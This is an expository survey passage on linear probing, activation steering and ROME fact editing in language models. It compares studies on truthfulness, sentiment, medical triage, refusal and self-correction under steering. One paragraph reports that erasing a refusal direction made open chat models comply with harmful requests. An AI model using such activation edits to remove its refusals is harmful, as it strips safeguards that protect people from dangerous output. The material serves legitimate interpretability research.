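### Comparing directions at the same side effect

Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, tested the question in the middle layers of three models: Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B. They compared 14 directions, most of them from the formula

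w = (Σ + λI)⁻¹Δμ

where I is the identity matrix. When λ is small, the formula corrects strongly for correlated noise, as the best probe in the two-number example does. As λ grows, the correction fades and w approaches the mean difference, which served as the last of the 14. They measured λ in units of τ, the average within-class variance of a number in the hidden state.

For truthfulness, they used true and false answers to the 817 questions of TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. They measured how much steering changed the probability of the true answer relative to the best false one. For sentiment, they used 2,000 Yelp reviews and measured how much steering raised the probability of words like "great" relative to words like "terrible" after "Overall, the experience was". They computed the directions from half of the questions and reviews and tested them on the rest.

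Pushing a model harder along a direction changes more of its behavior, so a direction could seem to steer well just by disrupting the model. To prevent this, Sadeghi and Becker compared all directions at strengths that shifted the model's next-word predictions on 200 unrelated Wikipedia sentences by the same small amount.

In every model and for both concepts, probing worked best when λ was between τ and 3τ, with an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98, compared with 0.60 to 0.89 for the mean difference. Steering worked best when λ was between 10τ and 316τ, where the direction is much closer to the mean difference. For truthfulness, the best probe had 21 to 64% of the mean difference's steering effect. For sentiment, it steered about as well as the mean difference (99 to 111%), and some directions between the two steered 27 to 56% better.

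The sentiment result depended on the choice of texts. Probing used up to 120 words of each review, while the steering prompts contained only the first 24 words and the closing phrase. Sadeghi and Becker therefore ran a control with matching texts for probing and steering. The table gives the steering effect of the direction at λ = τ, near the best probe, as a percentage of the mean difference's effect.

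| Concept and model | Original texts | Matching texts |
|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness, Llama | 21% | 29% |
| Truthfulness, Qwen | 25% | 19% |
| Truthfulness, Gemma | 64% | 130% |
| Sentiment, Llama | 76% | 22% |
| Sentiment, Qwen | 79% | 34% |
| Sentiment, Gemma | 100% | 54% |

With matching texts, the results for sentiment look much more like those for truthfulness, and the advantage of the in-between directions remains only in Qwen. Gemma's 130% is less impressive than it seems, because removing an instruction from the prompt had cut the mean difference's effect by about two thirds. In all six rows, steering still peaked closer to the mean difference than probing did. There is therefore good evidence for a gap between the two peaks in these models, but how much steering effect is lost by using a probe varies a great deal.

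A simple calculation explains much of the pattern. It assumes that only the part of a push along the mean difference has any effect. In the two-number example, that part was 0.74 of a unit push. For the directions near the best probes in these models, it was only 0.25 to 0.46. The limit on side effects allowed a push 1.3 to 1.5 times as hard as one along the mean difference, which was too little to make up for the difference. The calculation correctly predicted where steering would peak in all six cases. It was worse at predicting how strong the steering would be, giving 33% for truthfulness in Gemma at λ = τ when the measured value was 64%. Gemma's mean difference seems to contain a large component that helps with neither reading nor steering. As a probe, the mean difference scored only 0.60 for truthfulness and 0.63 for sentiment, not far above guessing, yet pushing along it still changed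 the model's behaviour.

Sadeghi and Becker repeated the comparison at ten layers in each model, with six directions instead of 14. Directions closer to the mean difference tended to steer better in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept. The exception was truthfulness at an early layer of Llama, where the mean difference did not steer the model at all.

The sweep also showed that a layer where a probe reads well may be a poor place to steer. In Llama, the best truthfulness probe had an AUROC of 0.946 at layer 10 and 0.937 at layer 28. Pushing the hidden state along the mean difference by the same fraction of its size improved the true answer's log-probability margin by 0.455 at layer 10 but by only 0.011 at layer 28. This may be because the information remains in the hidden state after the model has finished using it.

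These experiments have two limits for anyone who wants to change a belief. A larger margin for the true answer does not always change which answer the model gives. And truthfulness and sentiment are broad properties of text, so the results don't show how the two kinds of direction would compare for a single fact, such as the location of the Space Needle.

### Moving directions between models

If separately trained models represent a concept in similar ways, a direction from one should work in another. Sadeghi and Becker tested this by fitting linear maps between the hidden states of each pair of models, using only neutral text. To transfer a steering direction from Llama to Qwen, they applied the Llama-to-Qwen map to it. Using Llama's probe on Qwen requires the Qwen-to-Llama map instead, because Qwen's hidden state must first be converted into Llama's coordinates.

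The choice of rule made a large difference, as Yao and colleagues' distinction between probes and shifts would suggest. Gemma's mean difference had 62 to 81% of the steering effect of Llama's or Qwen's own mean difference when it was transferred by the steering rule, but at most 7% when it was transferred by the probe rule.

With the correct rules, transferred probes kept 81 to 91% of the above-chance AUROC of the receiving model's own probe. Transferred mean differences kept 44 to 93% of the steering effect. They kept a smaller share than the probes did in 11 of 12 cases (six ordered pairs of models, with two concepts each). This suggests that the models are more alike in how a concept can be read than in how it can be changed.

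The evidence for that is weak, however. Before the experiment, Sadeghi and Becker decided to call a direction strongly shared if it kept at least 80% of its performance and weakly shared if it kept less than 50%. One of the 12 cases was strongly shared for probes and weakly shared for steering, two were strongly shared for both, and nine were inconclusive, mostly because steering fell between the thresholds. AUROC also overstates how well the probes transferred, since it changes little when a probe is already close to perfect. On a scale without this ceiling, probes kept 65 to 79% of their performance and did better than steering in nine cases. The maps also fitted the truthfulness and sentiment texts less well than neutral text, which may explain some of the loss in steering.

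### Steering without decoding

A direction can also steer a model toward an answer that a decoder cannot find in its hidden states. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (Nadaf, 2026) studied function vectors, which make a model perform a task such as naming a country's capital. A function vector is the average hidden state at the end of prompts that include worked examples of the task, minus the average for prompts that don't. Nadaf computed function vectors for 12 tasks in six models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and added them to the hidden states for prompts without examples.

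Nadaf used the logit lens to look for the answers in the unsteered models. This method passes a hidden state from a middle layer directly to the model's output step and checks which words score highest. Nadaf counted a task as decodable if the correct word was in the lens's top ten for more than 10% of examples, and as steerable if the function vector produced the correct answer more than 10% of the time.

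Nadaf expected to find tasks that were decodable but not steerable. Only 3 of the 72 combinations of task and model were like this, while 10 were steerable but not decodable. In the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, steering with the function vector produced the correct capital 88% of the time, but the capital could be decoded with the lens for only 5.6% of countries, even at the best layer.

The logit lens is a weak decoder because it detects only information that is already in the form the output step uses. Letting it rescale and shift each number in the hidden state closed only 1 of the 14 gaps tested. A small neural network closed 5 of the 10 gaps it was tested on. For capitals in Llama, the network placed the right answer in its top ten 40% of the time, 27 percentage points more often than a control network trained on shuffled labels.

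Three of the five remaining gaps involve naming the colour of an object. The test had little chance of finding anything there, because so few colours are possible that the control networks placed the right one in their top ten at least 88% of the time. A stronger decoder explains half of the original ten cases, and only two of the rest are clear gaps, namely first letters in Llama and synonyms in Mistral.

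Even these two may not show that steering works on unreadable information. A function vector acts more like an instruction to perform a task than like an answer. The vectors worked best in early layers, and the answers became readable, if at all, much later. A probe that looked for the task instead of the answer might have succeeded. The scoring was also more lenient for steering, which usually counted as a success if the answer appeared anywhere in the next few tokens, while the logit lens was scored on a single token. Still, someone who relied on the logit lens to choose what to steer would have rejected several function vectors that worked.

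Nalagatla, Evana and Zhang (2026), in *The Signs Were Always There*, found a similar separation with a different method. They identified the numbers in the hidden state whose signs, positive or negative, best detect a concept such as food. They then used the model's output weights to find the signs that most favour words for that concept. The two rankings of numbers were almost unrelated, with correlations of 0.01 to 0.11. Reversing the detecting signs suppressed a concept, but enforcing them did not produce it. Adding the signs derived from the output weights, at a different point in the model, introduced the concept into fluent text 60 to 77% of the time. The two sets come from different parts of the model, so some of the mismatch may reflect how the paper defined them.

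### Before using a probe to steer

The easiest check is to compute the mean difference from the probe's own training examples and measure the angle between it and the probe's direction. If the angle is large, most of a push along the probe's direction will probably change something other than the concept. Someone who has the probe but not its labelled examples can multiply its weights by the covariance matrix of ordinary hidden states, as Haufe and colleagues recommend, to estimate the direction in which hidden states vary with the concept.

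The next step is to steer with the probe, the mean difference, a few directions between those two and a random direction, each scaled to cause the same side effect. The random direction shows how much any push of that size would do. Side effects are convenient to measure on neutral sentences, but two pushes that disturb those sentences equally may not disturb the intended task equally, so the comparison should include text from that task. The texts used to compute a direction should also resemble the prompts it will steer, given how much the sentiment results changed when they did. The layer should be chosen for its steering results, because probe accuracy varies too little between layers to guide the choice.

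A failed push along a probe's direction, like the one Han and colleagues reported, is also poor evidence that a model does not use the concept. The direction may be a good filter but contain little of the pattern. Pushing along the mean difference instead would help to test this.

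## Steering a model while it runs

Pushing a hidden state along a direction can change a model's behavior as well as test what the model uses. If a push reliably changed the model's answers and little else, developers could change the model without training it, and turn the change on and off at will. Experiments from 2023 and 2024 made this look achievable. Later comparisons found that steering works much better for some kinds of change than for others, and that correcting a model's errors is among the hardest changes to make.

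### Choosing and testing a push

Most methods add the same vector to the hidden states at one layer:

new h = h + a × w

The direction w has length 1, and a sets the strength. Anyone using this formula has to choose a layer, a direction, a strength and a set of tokens. The usual layer is near the middle of the model, so that later layers can act on the change, and the usual direction is a mean difference. Strength is harder to choose, because too weak a push does nothing and too strong a push produces gibberish. Hidden states are also much longer in some models than in others, so the same strength can be a slight push in one model and a drastic one in another. Sadeghi and Becker scaled each push to the length of the hidden state, and still used pushes ten times weaker in Gemma than in Llama or Qwen. Some researchers apply the push only at the last token of the prompt, and others apply it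 at every token the model writes.

The basic control is again a random direction of the same length. Another good check is to reverse the push, which should reverse the effect.

Walsh and Barkett (2026), in *Representation Without Control*, ran this second check on Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model. They studied the difference between a gain or loss that exists only on paper and one already settled. People tend to take more risks after a paper loss and fewer after a settled one. Walsh and Barkett computed a mean difference from 756 pairs of prompts, and it also separated the two situations in new prompts. They then used it to steer the model while it answered 648 questions about how much to bet or invest, up to 1,000 Swiss francs. Pushing toward "settled" raised the average bet by 7 to 15 francs, but pushing toward "on paper" also raised it by 12 francs. The median change was zero at every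 strength. Without the reversed push, the small increases could have been mistaken for an effect. However, the models they tested did not follow the human pattern even without steering, so the distinction may never have had much influence on the bets.

Researchers also have to measure the damage a push does. A push that fixes six wrong answers and spoils six right ones doesn't improve overall accuracy, and one that fixes more than it spoils may still make the model worse at unrelated tasks. Researchers should choose the strength of the push using one set of prompts and report results on another, because otherwise the best of many strengths will look good partly by luck.

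### The early successes

In 2023, a team that included some of the Othello-GPT researchers introduced inference-time intervention. They used probes to find the attention heads whose outputs best separated true answers from false ones, and pushed those outputs toward truth while the model wrote. On TruthfulQA, this raised the share of truthful answers from Alpaca, a fine-tuned version of the first LLaMA model, from 32.5% to 65.1%. TruthfulQA suits steering because a general push away from popular misconceptions can fix many answers at once.

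Not every method has produced this gain. Liu (2026), in *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering*, added a mean difference for truthfulness at a single late layer of Llama-3.1-8B. Accuracy on TruthfulQA's multiple-choice questions rose by 0.3 to 3.1 percentage points from a baseline of 48.9%, but none of the gains was statistically significant.

Refusal has been easier to steer. In 2024, Arditi and colleagues computed the mean difference between activations on harmful and harmless requests in 13 open chat models. When they erased this direction, the models complied with harmful requests, and when they added it, the models refused harmless ones. Liu used a small version of this experiment to check that the steering code worked. Pushing Llama toward refusal raised the number of refusals from 4 to 9 out of 50 borderline requests. Pushing it toward compliance made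 no difference, but with only 4 refusals to begin with, there were few to remove.

The best-known demonstration used a sparse autoencoder (SAE). Anthropic researchers found a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in Claude 3 Sonnet and clamped it, which means holding the feature at a fixed strength c whatever the text is about. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, give the steps. The SAE encodes the hidden state, the researcher sets one feature to c, the decoder rebuilds the state, and the researcher adds back whatever the SAE had failed to reconstruct. Everything except the chosen feature cancels out, leaving

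new h = h + (c − f) × d

where f is the strength the feature would have had and d is its direction. Clamping is therefore ordinary steering with a strength that adjusts itself at every token. With the bridge feature at ten times its normal maximum, Claude claimed to be the Golden Gate Bridge. The feature clearly had a causal effect, but not a selective one, as the bridge came up in answers to questions that had nothing to do with it.

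### Steering compared with asking

None of these demonstrations compared steering with telling the model what to do. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) made that comparison in *AXBENCH* for hundreds of concepts, using Gemma models with 2 and 9 billion parameters. For each concept, they generated 144 training texts, half with the concept and half without. They then tested how well each method detected the concept in new texts, and how well it made the model include the concept while following an unrelated instruction.

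A judge model rated each steered response 0, 1 or 2 for including the concept, for following the instruction and for fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5, and a 0 on any of the three gives 0. Wu and colleagues tried 14 strengths for each concept, chose the one that scored best on half of the instructions and reported its score on the other half.

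Besides familiar methods, AxBench tested LoRA, a kind of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights, and its own method, ReFT-r1, which trains one direction to both detect a concept and steer the model toward it.

| Method | Detecting the concept (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA | not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Mean difference | 0.942 | 0.239 |
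| SAE feature | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

The mean difference detected concepts best, though its lead over the probe and ReFT-r1 was too small to be significant. Detection was fairly easy, since a classifier that only counted words scored 0.914. The methods differed much more in steering. The probe detected concepts as well as the mean difference did but steered less than half as well, which fits the finding that reading and steering favour different directions. Prompting beat every method that steered hidden states, and its lead was largest in the bigger model. Increasing the steering strength always made responses follow the instruction less well.

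The training texts may have put the supervised directions at a disadvantage. GPT-4o mini wrote the texts that contained the concept, while Gemma itself wrote those without it. The mean difference between the two sets probably includes some of the difference between the two models' writing styles, so steering along it would partly change style rather than the concept.

Jørgensen and Hansen replied in 2026 with a paper, claiming in its title that SAEs can outperform simple baselines. They suspected that AxBench's labels for SAE features were at fault, because another language model had written them. They relabelled features using the tags that people put on Stack Exchange posts, so a feature active mainly in posts tagged "baseball" was labelled "baseball". They filtered out features with little influence on the model's output, then kept the 50 best matches for each forum. With these labels,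 SAE steering in Gemma's 9-billion-parameter model scored close to LoRA for several forums, but still below prompting.

The reply shows that bad labels had made SAEs look worse than they are, but it does not show that SAEs match fine-tuning, because Jørgensen and Hansen took LoRA's score from AxBench, which used different concepts. LoRA might also have improved with the simpler labels, as prompting did. Jørgensen and Hansen also started from features that matched a label well, whereas someone who wants to change a particular belief may not find a good feature for it. They call feature steering "controlled damage", which they think makes it less useful in production than in research.

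Prompting is a hard baseline to beat because developers train chat models to follow instructions. AxBench also measured whether a concept appeared in the text, not what the model treated as true. A model can mention baseball in a recipe without changing its beliefs about baseball. The closest tests of changing a belief try to correct a model's error when the right answer seems to be readable inside the model.

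### Correcting missed medical hazards

Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability without actionability*, tested Qwen2.5-7B on medical triage. They gave it 400 patient messages and asked whether each described a hazard and what to do about it. Physicians had judged 144 of the messages hazardous. Qwen detected 65 of these and missed 79. Yet a probe on its hidden states distinguished hazardous from harmless messages with an AUROC of 0.982.

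Basu and colleagues trained an SAE on Qwen and found 3,695 features associated with hazards. They set the top 20 to their average strength in the hazards Qwen had detected, and then to twice that. Neither change fixed any of the 79 missed hazards or spoiled any of the 65 correct detections. They also subtracted the mean hidden state of missed hazards from that of detected ones, and added the resulting vector at layer 23. At strength 1, the vector fixed 5 and spoiled 5, while a random vector fixed 7 and spoiled 7. At strength 10, it fixed 19 and spoiled 4, the best result in the study. They conclude that the model has near-perfect knowledge, but that current methods mostly cannot turn it into correct answers.

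The evidence is weaker than this suggests. The SAE was trained on only 62,662 hidden states, all from the same 400 messages, and was barely sparse, with 1,455 features active on an average token. Clamping changed no responses in any condition, even when the features were random. Basu and colleagues suggest that later layers compensated for the change, but even then it would normally alter a few words somewhere in hundreds of long responses. More likely, the change was tiny or the code never applied it, so this result is weak evidence about SAE steering in general.

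The probe's score is also hard to interpret. A physician wrote 132 of the 144 hazardous messages, while 188 of the 256 harmless ones came from real patient records. A classifier given only each message's source would have an AUROC of about 0.83. Basu and colleagues report no score for either source alone, so much of the probe's success may come from differences in style. The probe already scored 0.964 at the first layer, before the model had done much processing, so most of what it detects is close to the surface of the text. The best layer scored only 0.018 higher.

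Basu and colleagues describe a gap of 53 percentage points between Qwen's internal knowledge and its output. They subtracted the share of hazards that Qwen detected, 45.1%, from the probe's AUROC of 98.2%. These numbers measure different things. AUROC measures how well a score ranks hazardous cases above harmless ones, while the share detected also depends on how readily the model flags a case as hazardous. For a system that answers only yes or no, the AUROC is the average of its accuracy on hazardous and on harmless cases. Qwen's accuracy was 45.1% on hazardous cases and 84.4% on harmless ones, so its AUROC is about 65% and the gap is about 33 percentage points.

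Even that figure depends on how Basu and colleagues scored the responses. Their program searched for phrases such as "call your doctor" and missed advice like "contact the patient's healthcare provider". A better list of phrases raised Qwen's detection rate from 45% to 73%. That left 39 missed hazards instead of 79, so about half of the errors that steering was supposed to correct were apparently not errors. Basu and colleagues say that the scoring problem affects steered and unsteered responses equally and so does not bias the comparison. But a vector that separates "detected" from "missed" responses may partly separate two ways of wording the same advice, so some of the 19 corrections could be changes of wording.

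The steering test has other gaps. Basu and colleagues built the vector from the same 144 hazards they tested it on, and ran out of computing time before trying a random vector at strength 10. At strength 5, a random vector fixed three answers and spoiled nine, while theirs fixed ten more than it spoiled, so the direction probably mattered. However, they report no steering results for the 256 harmless messages, so a vector that made Qwen recommend urgent care to everyone would look just as successful.

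They also tested Steerling-8B, a model built to route its computations through thousands of labelled medical concepts. Switching off 20 concepts linked to hazards corrected 17 of 85 misses but lost 25 of 47 correct detections. Switching off random concepts did about as badly. Steerling was a poor candidate for correction because its unsteered answers were hardly better than chance.

### Correcting errors in reasoning

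Liu's main experiment had better controls, but its probe results were less impressive. Llama-3.1-8B answered each question from a medical exam ten times. If at least six answers were right, Liu classified the wrong ones as "overthinking", on the grounds that the model could reach the right answer but had reasoned its way to another. Liu then used a probe on the hidden state at the end of the response to try to distinguish overthinking from other errors.

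The probe was right 71.6% of the time, but always guessing "other error" would have been right 66.7% of the time, and the probe recognized only 34% of the overthinking cases. The paper's abstract gives 71.6% as the balanced accuracy, which is the average of the accuracies on the two classes, but the body gives it as 62.3%. The probe found a real but weak signal, so a failure to steer with it would not show that clearly readable information is useless for steering. A second probe, which distinguished overthinking from correct responses 81.5% of the time, is more relevant because the steering vectors were mean differences between those two groups.

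Liu tried 29 steering settings on 1,273 new questions, varying the direction, layer, strength and number of layers. None gave a reliable gain. A typical setting lowered accuracy by 0.2 points, with a margin of error of about 2.6 points either way, so any one setting could still have produced a small gain. The settings share questions and vectors, so they are not 29 independent tests. In the conditions Liu examined closely, steering was strong enough to change 38 to 56% of the answers, but it spoiled at least as many as it fixed. Steering every question along the direction shared by all types of error lowered accuracy by 12.1 points.

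Erasing the overthinking direction lowered the score by 3.6 points, while erasing random directions made little difference on a smaller set of questions. (The erasure used mean projection, a simpler method than LEACE, which the abstract names.) Liu attributes the drop to entanglement, meaning that the direction overlaps with others the model needs to answer correctly. Liu acknowledges that the model could equally well need the overthinking direction itself.

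To measure entanglement, Liu defined a direction's specificity as the share of its squared length that does not lie along the average of three error directions. Overthinking scored 0.119 and refusal 0.999, and Liu suggests that high specificity might predict which directions will steer well. The comparison is unfair because overthinking is one of the three directions in the average and so necessarily overlaps with it, while almost any direction unrelated to medical errors would score near 1. If three directions of length 1 have an average cosine similarity of c, their average specificity is 1 − (1 + 2c)/3. Liu's three have an average similarity of 0.82, which gives 0.12. The low score therefore only reflects how similar the three error directions are, and a high score would not show that a direction can be used for steering.

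Other remedies had mixed results. Ten different prompts did not reliably help, and asking the model to criticize its own answer lowered accuracy by 5.9 points. A small neural network that computed a separate push for each hidden state raised accuracy by 2.8 points, a statistically significant gain. It fixed 140 answers and spoiled 104. Taking the most common of ten answers raised accuracy by 7.4 points but took ten times as much computation. A probe for correctness was also useful without any steering. When Liu kept only the 60% of answers that the probe rated most likely to be right, accuracy rose by 5.5 points to 72.3%.

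Liang, Cheng and Wajid (2026), in *Decodable but Not Actionable*, report a similar failure, though with much stronger probe readings. They gave eight models the coordinates of shapes in engineering drawings and asked how two shapes were related, for example whether they were parallel. Probes scored about 0.7, where guessing scores 0.125 and a perfect score is 1, while the models' own answers scored between 0.03 and 0.34. Unlike Basu and colleagues, they also ran the probes on untrained copies of each model. Those probes scored around 0.5, so training had made the relations easier to read.

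Liang and colleagues then steered three of the models from "no constraint" toward "parallel" by adding a fixed vector. At the highest strength this succeeded in 0 to 7% of cases, no more consistently than with random directions. Changing the weights worked better. Fine-tuning with LoRA on just 400 labelled examples raised the same models' scores from 0.09–0.14 to 0.64–0.70. Fine-tuning may have taught the models something new, so this result does not prove that they already knew the relations.

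### Steering toward "I don't know"

Even if steering cannot supply the right answer, it may stop the model from giving a wrong one. Sadeghi and Becker tried this with 4,000 questions from PopQA, a set of factual questions, many on obscure subjects. Their three models, which could say "I don't know", each gave their most likely answer and then five randomly sampled ones. The researchers called a wrong answer confident if at least four of the samples repeated it, and uncertain if at most two did, provided that none of the six answers was right.

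They steered along the mean difference between questions where none of the six answers was right and questions where at least one was. The table shows the resulting increase in the share of "I don't know" answers, in percentage points. The random push had the same side effect on unrelated text.

| Model | Uncertain errors | Uncertain errors, random push | Confident errors | Right answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
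| Llama-3.1-8B | +44 | +7 | +5 | +7 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | +30 | +9 | +4 | +3 |
| Gemma-3-12B | +18 | +1 | +2 | +1 |

Steering turned many uncertain errors into admissions of ignorance but had little effect on confident errors, which are the closest thing in this experiment to false beliefs. It also rarely led a model to the right answer. For 33 to 71 questions per model, the most likely answer was wrong but at least one sampled answer was right. Steering corrected 11% of these errors in Llama and 3% in the other two models, while a random push corrected 6 to 9%. Sadeghi and Becker conclude that the right and wrong answers to such questions were nearly tied, so any small push could change which one the model gave.

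The direction may represent declining to answer more than not knowing. The models had declined to answer 68 to 92% of the questions that defined "unknown", and Sadeghi and Becker did not test a direction computed from wrong answers alone.

They also used a probe to decide when to steer. In Llama, steering only the questions that the probe flagged kept 65% of the gain on uncertain errors and reduced the loss of right answers from 7 points to 2. Using read access to guide write access in this way is sensible, but it was not clearly better than a method that needs no access to hidden states. In Llama, steering only when the model's first word was uncertain kept 90% of the gain and 46% of the loss of right answers. The probe did better in Qwen.

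### When a model recovers from steering

In Othello-GPT, the layer after an edit could restore a disc's original colour. Larger language models can sometimes recover more visibly, by detecting errors in their own text. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) asked five models 38 how-to questions while steering them toward unrelated SAE features. They set the steering strength for each feature so that first attempts scored about 30 out of 100 for relevance.

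In one case, Llama-3.3-70B was explaining how to calculate a probability while researchers steered it toward the topic of body positions. It began with standing, sitting and lying, then wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and gave a mostly sensible explanation while the steering continued. Under steering, the model restarted and improved in 3.8% of its responses, compared with under 1% for the four smaller models. Without steering, no model restarted in 7,892 responses. The researchers tested only one large model, so its size may not explain the difference. The count also leaves out any recovery that the model did not announce.

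When a steered model corrects itself, much of the effect seems to come from the model reading its own text. McKenzie and colleagues gave an unsteered Llama the beginning of an off-topic response, and it corrected itself 7 to 13.5% of the time, more often than the steered model did in the same test. But reading its own text explained only about half of how well the steered model stayed on topic after a correction. Switching off 26 features associated with self-correction reduced successful recoveries from 3.8% to 2.8%. Telling the model to get back on track if it strayed raised them to 14.8%.

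A rate of 3.8% means that the model rarely overcame the steering. But this steering was meant to be irrelevant, and McKenzie and colleagues point out that a model cannot distinguish harmful steering from helpful steering. Steering a model toward a claim that conflicts with the rest of the conversation could therefore meet the same resistance.

### What a fixed push can change

The successes and failures have a pattern that the arithmetic of steering helps to explain. Suppose someone steers the last hidden state, which the model compares with its word vectors. Apart from a rescaling step, the push adds a fixed amount to the log-odds of answer A over answer B:

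a × w · (vector for A − vector for B)

Because this amount is the same for every question, a push worth 2 in log-odds toward "I don't know" changes only the answers whose lead over "I don't know" is less than 2. This is roughly what happened in PopQA, where steering changed uncertain errors but not confident ones. A constant push also fits Liu's finding that steering made the model favour one option letter on the multiple-choice exam, even though the right letter varies from question to question.

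A fixed vector added in the middle layers can do more, because later layers combine it with the prompt. The function vector that made Llama name capitals selected the task, while the model's weights supplied a different city for each country. Steering can therefore improve answers when the model has the right information but is doing something other than reporting it, such as repeating a popular misconception. It helps much less when each error needs its own correction.

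Steering therefore works well on general tendencies, such as refusing, declining to answer, mentioning a topic or writing in a positive tone. A belief about a single fact is different, because a constant push toward "London" would make a model more likely to place the Space Needle, Pike Place Market and the Eiffel Tower there. Steering only when the prompt mentions the Space Needle would limit the damage. Any change to the Space Needle's time zone and currency would depend on later layers computing them from the altered state, as Othello-GPT computed its legal moves.

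Text that the model wrote while being steered stays in the conversation and can still influence the model after steering stops. But a new conversation starts without that text and with the same weights as before, so the model will again place the Space Needle in Seattle.

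## Rewriting a stored fact, and whether knowing its location helps

Unlike steering, a weight edit should carry over to new conversations. But choosing which of several billion weights to change is difficult. The best-known editing methods trace where a model recalls facts and then change the weights there, so they are a good test of whether reading a belief helps to rewrite it. The edits often work, but it is much less clear that they work because of the tracing.

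### Causal tracing

Meng and colleagues introduced causal tracing to find the hidden states that carry a fact from the subject of a prompt to the answer. It uses three kinds of model run.

1. Clean run. The model reads "The Space Needle is in downtown", and the researcher saves every hidden state and the probability of "Seattle".
2. Corrupted run. The researcher adds random noise to the initial hidden states of the tokens in the tower's name. The model can no longer tell what the prompt is about, and the probability of "Seattle" collapses.
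3. Restored run. The researcher repeats the corrupted run but puts one saved hidden state back at its original token and layer. The tracing effect of that state is the amount by which the probability of "Seattle" recovers.

Repeating the third run for every token and layer shows which hidden states matter. Meng and colleagues averaged the results over 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, a 2019 OpenAI model with 1.5 billion parameters and 48 layers. The noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring a single hidden state at layer 15, on the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 points. Restoring MLP outputs at that token recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention outputs. This is the main evidence for their claim that MLPs in the middle layers supply the fact at the end of the subject's name.

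The map covers hidden states, not the weights that supplied the fact.

### How ROME rewrites a fact

Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), from the same paper, treats the second half of an MLP as a lookup table. The key is the MLP's expanded and filtered list of numbers (it has nothing to do with the keys in attention), and the value is the MLP's compressed output. A matrix of weights, W, turns one into the other:

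value = W × key

At the last token of "Space Needle", the key identifies the tower and the value contains the information the layer adds about it. Editing the model to place the tower in London takes three steps.

1. Find the key. The editor runs the model on 50 short random texts followed by the tower's name, records the key at the last token and averages the results. This gives k.
2. Find a new value. With the weights fixed, the editor adjusts the MLP's output at that token by small steps until the model completes the prompt with "London". A penalty discourages changes to how the model completes "The Space Needle is a", so that it remains a tower. This gives v.
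3. Change W so that it turns k into v.

Many matrices would satisfy the third step. ROME chooses the one that changes the values of other keys least on average:

new W = W + (v − Wk)(C⁻¹k)ᵀ / (k · C⁻¹k)

The matrix C records how large each number in a key tends to be and which numbers tend to be large together. Meng and colleagues estimated it from Wikipedia text. The ᵀ turns a column of numbers into a row, so the product of the two vectors is a matrix.

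The formula combines a detector, C⁻¹k / (k · C⁻¹k), with a push, v − Wk. The detector measures how strongly a key resembles the Space Needle's key, and corrects for correlated numbers much as the best probe does. The push is the difference between the new value and the old one. A ROME edit therefore acts like steering that turns on when the model reads the tower's name.

### A worked example

Suppose keys and values have only two numbers each, and W is the identity matrix, so every value equals its key. The Space Needle's key is k = (1, 0), and its new value should be v = (0, 1). The two numbers in a key tend to rise together, with C = [[1, 0.5], [0.5, 1]].

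The push is v − Wk = (−1, 1). Inverting C gives C⁻¹k = (1.33, −0.67), and dividing by k · C⁻¹k = 1.33 gives the detector (1, −0.5). Their product is the change to the weights:

change = [[−1, 0.5], [1, −0.5]]

new W = [[0, 0.5], [1, 0.5]]

Every key receives the push multiplied by the detector's response to it.

| Key | Detector's response | Old value | New value |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), the Space Needle | 1 | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
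| (0.5, 1) | 0 | (0.5, 1) | (0.5, 1) |
| (0, 1) | −0.5 | (0, 1) | (0.5, 0.5) |
| (0.9, 0.2) | 0.8 | (0.9, 0.2) | (0.1, 1) |

The key (0.5, 1) keeps its value even though it overlaps with the Space Needle's key, while (0, 1) loses half of its value despite having no overlap. This happens because C reflects that when the second number in a key is 1, the first is typically about 0.5, so the formula protects that common combination rather than the rarer (0, 1). Without C, the detector would be (1, 0), which would protect (0, 1) and disturb (0.5, 1). Weighting by C cuts the average squared disturbance by a quarter in this example, but it does not guarantee that any particular fact is safe.

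The last row shows how the edit could corrupt neighbouring facts. If another Seattle landmark has the key (0.9, 0.2), it receives 80% of the push, and the model may also place it in London.

An edit can also fail to change related facts stored under other keys. To complete "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the", the model starts from Seattle's key, so an edit to the Space Needle's key need not affect the answer. Meng and colleagues acknowledge that ROME's edits work in one direction, and that changing both statements takes two edits. It is less clear whether the edit changes the tower's time zone. The model may look it up under the edited key, but the editor chose v to produce the word "London", and the method doesn't ensure that v also encodes London's time zone.

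### What the edits achieve

Meng and colleagues tested ROME on CounterFact, a collection of 21,919 false statements with rewordings and neighbouring facts. In GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters and 28 layers, ROME made the new answer more probable than the old one for 99.9% of the edited prompts and 99.1% of the rewordings. For neighbouring subjects, the share of prompts where the true answer was more probable than the new one fell from 83.0% to 78.9%. Ordinary fine-tuning of one layer did about as well on the edited prompts and rewordings, but reduced the score for neighbours to 10.3%. These scores are lenient because one answer only has to be more probable than the other.

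A single edit can still ruin a model. In *KnowledgeDebugger*, Benz, Stöpler and colleagues (2026) used ROME to make GPT-2 XL place China in Antarctica. The model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts ordinary text, rose about fiftyfold. Earlier researchers had found that such collapses happen when the subject of the edited fact is a single token at the start of the prompt. Here, the denominator in ROME's formula and the size of the weight change were both about a thousand times outside their usual ranges. A later version, R-ROME, reduces this instability by using the same averaged key throughout the formula.

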